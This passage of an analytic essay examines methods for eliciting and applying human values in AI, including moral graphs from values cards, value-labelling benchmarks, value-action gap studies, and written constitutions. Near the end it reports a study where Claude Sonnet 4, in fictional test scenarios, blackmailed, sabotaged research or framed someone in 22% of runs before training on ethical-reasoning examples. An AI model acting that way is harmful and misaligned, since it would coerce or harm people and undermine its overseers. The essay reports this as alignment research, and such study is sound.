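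The trial produced 100 links between its 85 cards. In an earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute gave a different count of 71 possible links with enough votes, two of which it dropped because people disagreed about their direction. The paper reports only one small cycle, in which a chain of "wiser" judgements leads back to where it started. The researchers ignored the links in that cycle when ranking the cards.

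One cycle is fewer than many people would expect on subjects like abortion, but people had linked fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of cards, so many of the 85 cards had little chance of being in a cycle. The links also rest on few votes. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per link on average.

The researchers showed each participant their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of participants who endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, since people can think they lost a vote fairly and still believe they were right.

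### General or just vague?

A card is more useful if it also works in situations its interview didn't cover. To test whether cards do, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in their own. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalise.

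Vague cards would produce the same result, since a card like "The AI should always do the right thing" would be equally popular in every scenario. The 38% figure is evidence against the most extreme version of this worry, since participants rejected most of the cards they saw. But a card could be specific enough that some people dislike it and still be too vague to guide a reply.

The way cards were selected also made a tie more likely. Participants saw the six cards closest in meaning to their own from a pool of popular and recent ones, so a card from another scenario appeared only if it resembled theirs. The result therefore shows that people like cards similar to their own, whichever scenario they come from, which is a much weaker finding than that cards in general carry over between scenarios.

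Researchers could tell whether a card is general or just vague by checking whether it changes a model's answers. They could have the model answer a new question with and without the card, then ask people which answer followed it. If people could tell, and the card's author preferred that answer, the card would be both general and specific. If the two answers looked the same, the card would be vague, however many people had chosen it. It would also help to include scenarios where a card clearly shouldn't apply. "Igniting Curiosity" may suit a boy who avoids his homework, but would be a poor guide for answering someone who asks how to make a weapon.

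### Who decides what the context is?

Contexts are supposed to keep a value from being applied too widely, so it matters who defines them. In the trial, the researchers picked the three scenarios and a language model wrote the contexts. Participants saw the context when they judged a story, but they could only answer yes, no or not sure. Someone who thought "when the user is in distress" was the wrong description of the Christian girl's situation could not replace it with "when a life is at stake".

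A language model also chooses the context when the graph is in use. In a demonstration, GPT-4 wrote a short description of the conversation so far, looked for similar contexts in the graph and followed the winning cards. This lets the value change with the situation, for example when a user who asked for advice begins to panic. But a small mistake can bring in the wrong value. If the model mistakes a tired parent for a distressed one, it may offer comfort when the parent wanted a plan for homework.

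Re3Culture gave its participants more say, and their choices differed by culture. Singaporeans picked questions about religion and about politics more often than the four-culture average, each by about two percentage points. Chinese participants picked family questions 1.3 points more often. These differences are small, and participants chose from questions that language models had already filtered. But the differences suggest that a graph built from one group's scenarios could contain a lot about that group's concerns and little about anyone else's.

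A system could let people correct its reading of the context as well as the value. When it relies on a card, it could show the user what kind of situation it has inferred. The parent could then say "I'm not upset, I just need ideas", which is much easier than explaining which value should guide the reply.

### Does "wiser" carry over from one link to the next?

PageRank treats a vote for A over B as indirect support for D when D beats A. This makes sense only if "wiser" is transitive, meaning that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence is mainly that participants accepted their own card's place between its two neighbours, which doesn't show how people would compare those neighbours with each other.

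One person's judgements could fail to carry over across several steps because each step may preserve something different. A parent might move from discipline to curiosity because both help a child achieve things, and then from curiosity to letting the child follow whatever delights him, because delight was what made curiosity valuable. The second step drops the concern for achievement, so the parent might well think that discipline is wiser than following every delight.

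Groups can have this problem even when every member is consistent. Suppose three people rank the cards from wisest to least wise, and their rankings are D, A, B; A, B, D; and B, D, A. Two of the three think A is wiser than B, two think D is wiser than A, and two think B is wiser than D. If the system asks only about the first two pairs, it gets the graph in the earlier calculation, with D on top at 0.47 and B last at 0.18, even though most of the group ranks B above D.

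If the system also asked about B and D, the links would form a cycle and all three cards would score a third. Researchers could check how common such cycles are by asking new participants to compare the cards at the ends of two-link chains in the graph. Because the graph has so few links, this would be a better test than counting existing cycles.

### When no third value settles it

Some conflicts go away when people find a third value that both sides consider wiser. According to the Institute, Republicans and Democrats often started from different cards and then agreed on another one. Participants also thought it wiser for ChatGPT to help users find a mentor or explore their options than to give them a list of viewpoints. People who wanted the girl to hear from her church and people who wanted her to decide for herself could both accept that approach.

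In other cases the graph gives no ranking. Participants found neither "Igniting Curiosity" nor fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because moving between them means caring about something different. Suppose the boy is absorbed in programming a game and his parents want him at dinner. Both cards apply, and the graph doesn't show which should give way. Klingefjord and colleagues say that they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time, and that the model can then use its own discretion. It would then rely on priorities from its earlier training, which no participant had seen or voted on.

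The 4% figure probably understates how often values conflict in this way. GPT-4 wrote stories only for pairs where one card could plausibly be a wiser version of the other, which means that many pairs of values with little in common would never have come to a vote.

A conflict can also remain after the graph has ranked the cards. "Religious Adherence", the card the chatbot gave the woman who quoted "Thou shalt not kill", ended up below "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under the winning card, ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Someone who believes that the commandment comes first wouldn't see this as a wiser version of her value, because the girl's conscience might permit what the commandment forbids. She would have been outvoted, and the winning card would not include her view.

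Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some questions are about who gets their way and have no balancing value. They expect these to appear as cycles, and suggest either separate models for different people or a vote. With separate models, the woman could have an assistant that puts the commandment first, but the girl might have a different one, and the disagreement would move to whoever decides which one she uses. A vote would give everyone the same assistant, including those who voted against it. A system that uses a vote should at least record who rejected the result and why, so that it doesn't later report that they agreed.

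## How well do language models read and apply stated values?

In the methods described so far, language models labelled the values in people's sentences, wrote the values cards and decided which context a conversation belonged to. If a model misreads a sentence, or reads it correctly but acts on something else, even a careful interview does little for the person interviewed.

### Finding values in a sentence

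Researchers test how well programs identify values by having people label the values in a large collection of texts, then checking how many of those labels a program can reproduce. Yeste and Rosso tried out broad groups of values on one such collection, which consists of sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half the sentences have no label, and only 6% have more than one. A value counts as present whether people are achieving it or being denied it, so "Our streets are safe again" and "Nobody here feels safe" would both get a label for security.

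The score for one value is

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels given + labels expected)

Suppose the annotators found tradition in 100 sentences. A program that finds it in 110 sentences, and is right about 33 of them, scores (2 × 33) / (100 + 110), or 0.314. Researchers then average the scores for all 19 values on the annotators' list.

That example has the same score as the best program in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a small model trained on almost 45,000 of the labelled sentences. Yeste and Rosso also tested three general-purpose language models from 2024 or 2025, giving them a definition of each value but no labelled examples. The best of these scored 0.241, although it was more than 600 times larger than the small model. Yeste and Rosso call these models' scores a floor, because a few examples or better prompts might raise them. We can't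 tell from these results how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Reading the whole article raised the small model's score from 0.260 to 0.285 but lowered the scores of the three general-purpose models, some slightly and some clearly. Short notes on how to tell similar values apart helped all the models on average, though not in every case. In one article, a minister argues that keeping up living standards requires immigration. Given only that sentence, the small model labelled it as caring for others. When it also had the article and some notes on the security of society, it switched to security, which was the annotators' label. In another sentence from the same article, an official concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The model had correctly labelled this as respect for rules, but the notes led it to add security.

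In the second case, the model wrongly labeled the article's topic as a value expressed in the sentence. The same mistake is easy to make with slogans, because they often contain little more than a topic and a demand.

Information about how values relate to one another doesn't seem to help models much either. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, adjusted a program to make it less likely to give one sentence two labels from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Its labels fitted the theory better but were no more accurate. A large language model scored slightly lower when given a description of the circle (0.240, down from 0.243). People sometimes express opposing values in one sentence, so labels that fit the theory can still be wrong.

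The researchers also warn against treating such labels as evidence that a person holds a value. A candidate who writes "Our traditions are under threat" has expressed the value of tradition but may not hold it.

### Whose reading is right?

All these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct. *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much readers agree about which values a text expresses. Five computer science students read 50 short texts in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices about energy policy. For each text, the students could pick any number of values from a long list, which the researchers then merged into 20 groups. The students' agreement on values was barely above chance, at 0.014 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the topic of each text was much higher, at 0.51.

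The researchers then had a small language model predict each student's labels. With no information about the student, its average F1 was 0.217. When they showed it how that student had marked the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the same text and nine similar ones, the average rose to about 0.35, and to 0.444 for the student who knew most about value theory. Any one of the four kinds of information alone helped little or not at all.

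Five students and 50 texts are a very small sample, but a much larger study points to the same conclusion. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people made 32,370 judgements about the values in 5,211 social media posts. They agreed little with one another or with language models. Predictions tailored to one reader were closer to that reader's judgements than other people's judgements were.

Readers agree more when the task is narrower. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators chose one main value out of ten for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Two annotators chose the same value 62% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.58. But two AI models had already agreed on the main value of every text, so these texts were probably clearer than most of what people write.

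Some of the errors behind a score of 0.314 may therefore be readings that another sensible person would share. A more serious problem for value learning is that the labels in all of these studies came from readers, so a program could match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the writer. The Dutch residents knew the reasons for what they wrote better than the five students did, and a researcher could have asked some of them.

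### From a definition to a case

A model might be able to define a value but fail to recognise an example of it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked inside six small, openly available models for a connection between these two abilities, using ten values such as equality, patriotism and curiosity. The models had roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

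As a model reads a word, it turns the word and its context into a long list of numbers, x. The researchers took hundreds of abstract passages about each value and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how strongly each word related to the value, from 0 to 6. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts those ratings from the model's internal numbers:

score = max(0, w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. If the probe for curiosity gives high scores to passages about curiosity and low ones to passages about discipline, the model's internal state must contain information that separates the two.

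The researchers then applied the same probes to accounts of concrete events and to the reasoning behind particular decisions. In one example, which never uses the word "curiosity", children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering its faded entries. Although the probes had been trained only on abstract passages, in all six models they scored texts about their own value higher than texts about other values.

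To find out whether the models use this information, Zhang and colleagues changed it by adding a multiple of w to x while a model was reading, a technique called steering. When they strengthened a value this way, the models more often judged that an event involved it and more often chose an action that served it. Weakening the value had the opposite effect.

Steering had no clear effect on how the models judged abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors, but it may simply be hard to change a model's judgment of an obvious case, at any level of abstraction. Nearly all the abstract passages were obvious cases, whereas the researchers had removed such cases from the concrete texts before steering.

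The study is good evidence that what these models learn about a value in general carries over to particular cases, but it doesn't show that their idea of the value matches anyone else's. GPT-4o wrote or rated much of the material, and three other language models did the outside check. The probe for equality also gives a single number, so it can't distinguish someone who wants equal pay from someone who wants equal treatment by the police.

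### Professed values and chosen actions

Psychologists call the difference between what people say they value and what they do the value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven language models for this gap. It paired each of 12 countries with each of 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria or religion in the United States, and asked about 56 values in each setting. For each value, a model first rated how far it agreed, then separately chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. This gave 7,392 pairs of answers for each model.

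| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose for it | Share mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

A mismatch of about 15% is more significant than it may sound, because the models agreed with most values. Shen and colleagues report that 70–80% of all answers were on the "agree" side. A program that endorsed values at that rate and always chose the action expressing the value would be mismatched only 20–30% of the time, without using its own ratings at all. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to doing this, since almost all of its mismatches were values it rejected in words and then chose in action.

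The study's main score avoids this problem by measuring how well the rejections match. The models ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, while random answers would score about 0.3. Scores also depended on the setting. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 in scenarios set in the United States and 0.47 in those set in the Philippines.

Part of the gap may come from errors in the actions, which a language model wrote. When people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90, they accepted 88% as correct. If about one action in eight is mislabelled, that could account for a good share of the mismatches. In one published mismatch, a model endorsed loyalty and then chose to publicly criticise fellow members of a religious group when it disagreed with them. The study counts this as acting against loyalty, but many people argue with their congregation and are still loyal to it.

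Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison that included people. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as work, money and relationships, and had two language models write one action for each of Schwartz's ten values. From these they built VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 questions that each offer four actions based on different values. Ten models and 55 Americans answered the questions and filled in a standard values questionnaire. The researchers used the answers of the 47 Americans who paid enough attention.

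The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and the values behind the chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each profile contains only ten values, so the difference means little. The people weren't fully consistent either, choosing the same action 69% of the time when a scenario was repeated with its options in a new order.

Huang and colleagues conclude that both groups know their values better than they act on them. I think the questions explain part of this result. An action that expresses a love of novelty may be poor advice for someone in debt, even if the adviser loves novelty. The average choices of people and models correlated at 0.99, which suggests that some actions were better advice than others regardless of the adviser's values. Re3Culture's questionnaires also did not reliably predict how people rank values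 in concrete situations.

Participants also differed from one another more than the averages show. Some pairs chose in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.98), and others in nearly opposite ways (−0.79). The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, whether their developers were American or Chinese. A model that relied on its own choices would therefore give everyone much the same advice, which would suit the average participant well but some participants very badly.

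Matching an action to a named value was much easier. When the researchers named a value and asked which action fitted it best, four models were right 88.7% of the time. Two human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. The models did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance, but it may also be realistic, since someone who cares a great deal about achievement may still turn down a promotion when a parent is ill.

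Multiple-choice questions can't show why a model chose an action, so *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets eight models answer freely. Its 10,000 dilemmas, written in Chinese, each involve several values. In one, a pesticide dealer has three months to stop selling the toxic products that have poisoned the local river, while his father accuses him of betraying the family and rival dealers threaten a boycott. Two other language models match each answer to one or more of four prepared actions, then count how many of the considerations listed for each matched action the answer mentions. Each action has about 13 considerations, so an answer that mentions six scores about 46 out of 100 before the researchers weight the actions.

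GPT-5.1 did best in every category. But a model can earn points by mentioning the father and the boycott without giving either any weight, so the score measures how thorough an answer is more than what the model would do.

### Values as plain sentences

Developers often use ordinary sentences to tell a model what to value, either in a short prompt or in a long document. Edelman and colleagues call this values-as-text when it doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to each other. Their examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, and the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave.

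Suppose a system is instructed to be helpful to users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers might do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity. Edelman and colleagues argue that the system will therefore fall back on patterns from its training and interpret the word afresh in each situation, with no guarantee of consistency.

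They also think such systems are hard to repair. If one gives harmful advice, its developers can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined the two badly. Adding "but be safe" might make it refuse every medical question. Having it ask users what they mean only postpones the problem, because a system with no account of what a value is can't tell when an answer is good enough.

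Plain-text descriptions of values can also include things that aren't values. When a user develops instructions through a long conversation with an AI, it becomes difficult to separate what the user would have said on their own from what the AI suggested and the user accepted. The text can include slogans just as easily, and Edelman and colleagues argue that the system can't distinguish them from the values behind them.

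A capable model uses a great deal of background knowledge to interpret the sentences it reads. It has learned from many texts about exams, teachers and cheating, so it can work out that a take-home exam is supposed to show what the student can do alone. People rely on this kind of knowledge too. A new librarian told to be helpful doesn't need a formal definition to know that she shouldn't write a pupil's essay.

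VALACT-15K partly supports this reply, because the models matched actions to named values almost as well as the experts did. However, each question included one action written to fit the value. In the exam example, all three responses are helpful in some sense, and the system has to decide which sense matters.

Edelman and colleagues have a stronger case about checking. A model may answer this student well, but its developers can't tell from the words "be helpful" how it will answer the next one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests a partial remedy: have several models act as jurors and judge whether a reply follows a rule. The jurors may disagree about a vague rule such as "I aim to be a good and respectful model", but should mostly agree about a precise one. Developers could use disagreement to find sentences that are too vague to guide anything. They would learn less from agreement, because models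 can share a misreading. The ten models in VALACT-15K, for example, made almost identical choices.

A model still has to interpret values that are stated in a more structured form. A values card is made of sentences, so the model must judge whether a grower's price "barely covers his costs" or a user is "in distress". But the card narrows the question, which makes mistakes easier to spot. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the structured alternatives they favour are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

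### Giving reasons as well as rules

A written document can also include the reasons for the values it states. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets a few limits that Claude should never cross, but mostly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. Anthropic tries to explain its reasoning throughout. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to act well where such rules would fail.

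This answers part of the criticism, because a reason links one value to another. If the instruction to be helpful came with the explanation that people should leave a conversation better able to manage on their own, the system would have a reason to teach the student rather than give the answers. It would still need judgment to see that a traveller who asks when the next train is doesn't want a lesson in reading timetables.

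*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested whether including reasons in a model's training examples changes its behavior. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

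Another set of examples worked at least as well with far less text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the model never saw an AI resisting temptation. The most important step in preparing this set was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Training only on examples of good behaviour also generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never failed it. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios.

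These are large effects, but they don't all come from reasons. The examples with ethical reasoning may also have been better in other respects, since rewriting an answer can improve it in many ways. The experiments compared good actions with and without reasoning, while a closer test of the constitution would compare a list of principles with and without the reasons for each. And nearly everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the results show that reasons can help a model stick to a value, but not that they help it choose between two interpretations of "helpful".

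Kutasov and colleagues considered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without taking it in, as a person can repeat a slogan. They trained models on documents about the constitution and found that those that remembered it better also tended to behave better, so the models hadn't only memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

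A developer who wants a model to follow a value can write down the reason for it. When the value comes from a user's slogan, the reason is usually missing, and knowledge of the language can't fully replace it. A good model could probably list more meanings of "Buy local" than the shopper, but it would still need her answer about the coffee to tell which one she means.

A model can't ask people for their reasons if all it has is a document compiled from the public's statements. Edelman and colleagues are largely right about slogans in that setting. If a thousand people contribute "Abolish the Police", the model could accurately describe all their likely reasons, but the document wouldn't show how many people have each one.
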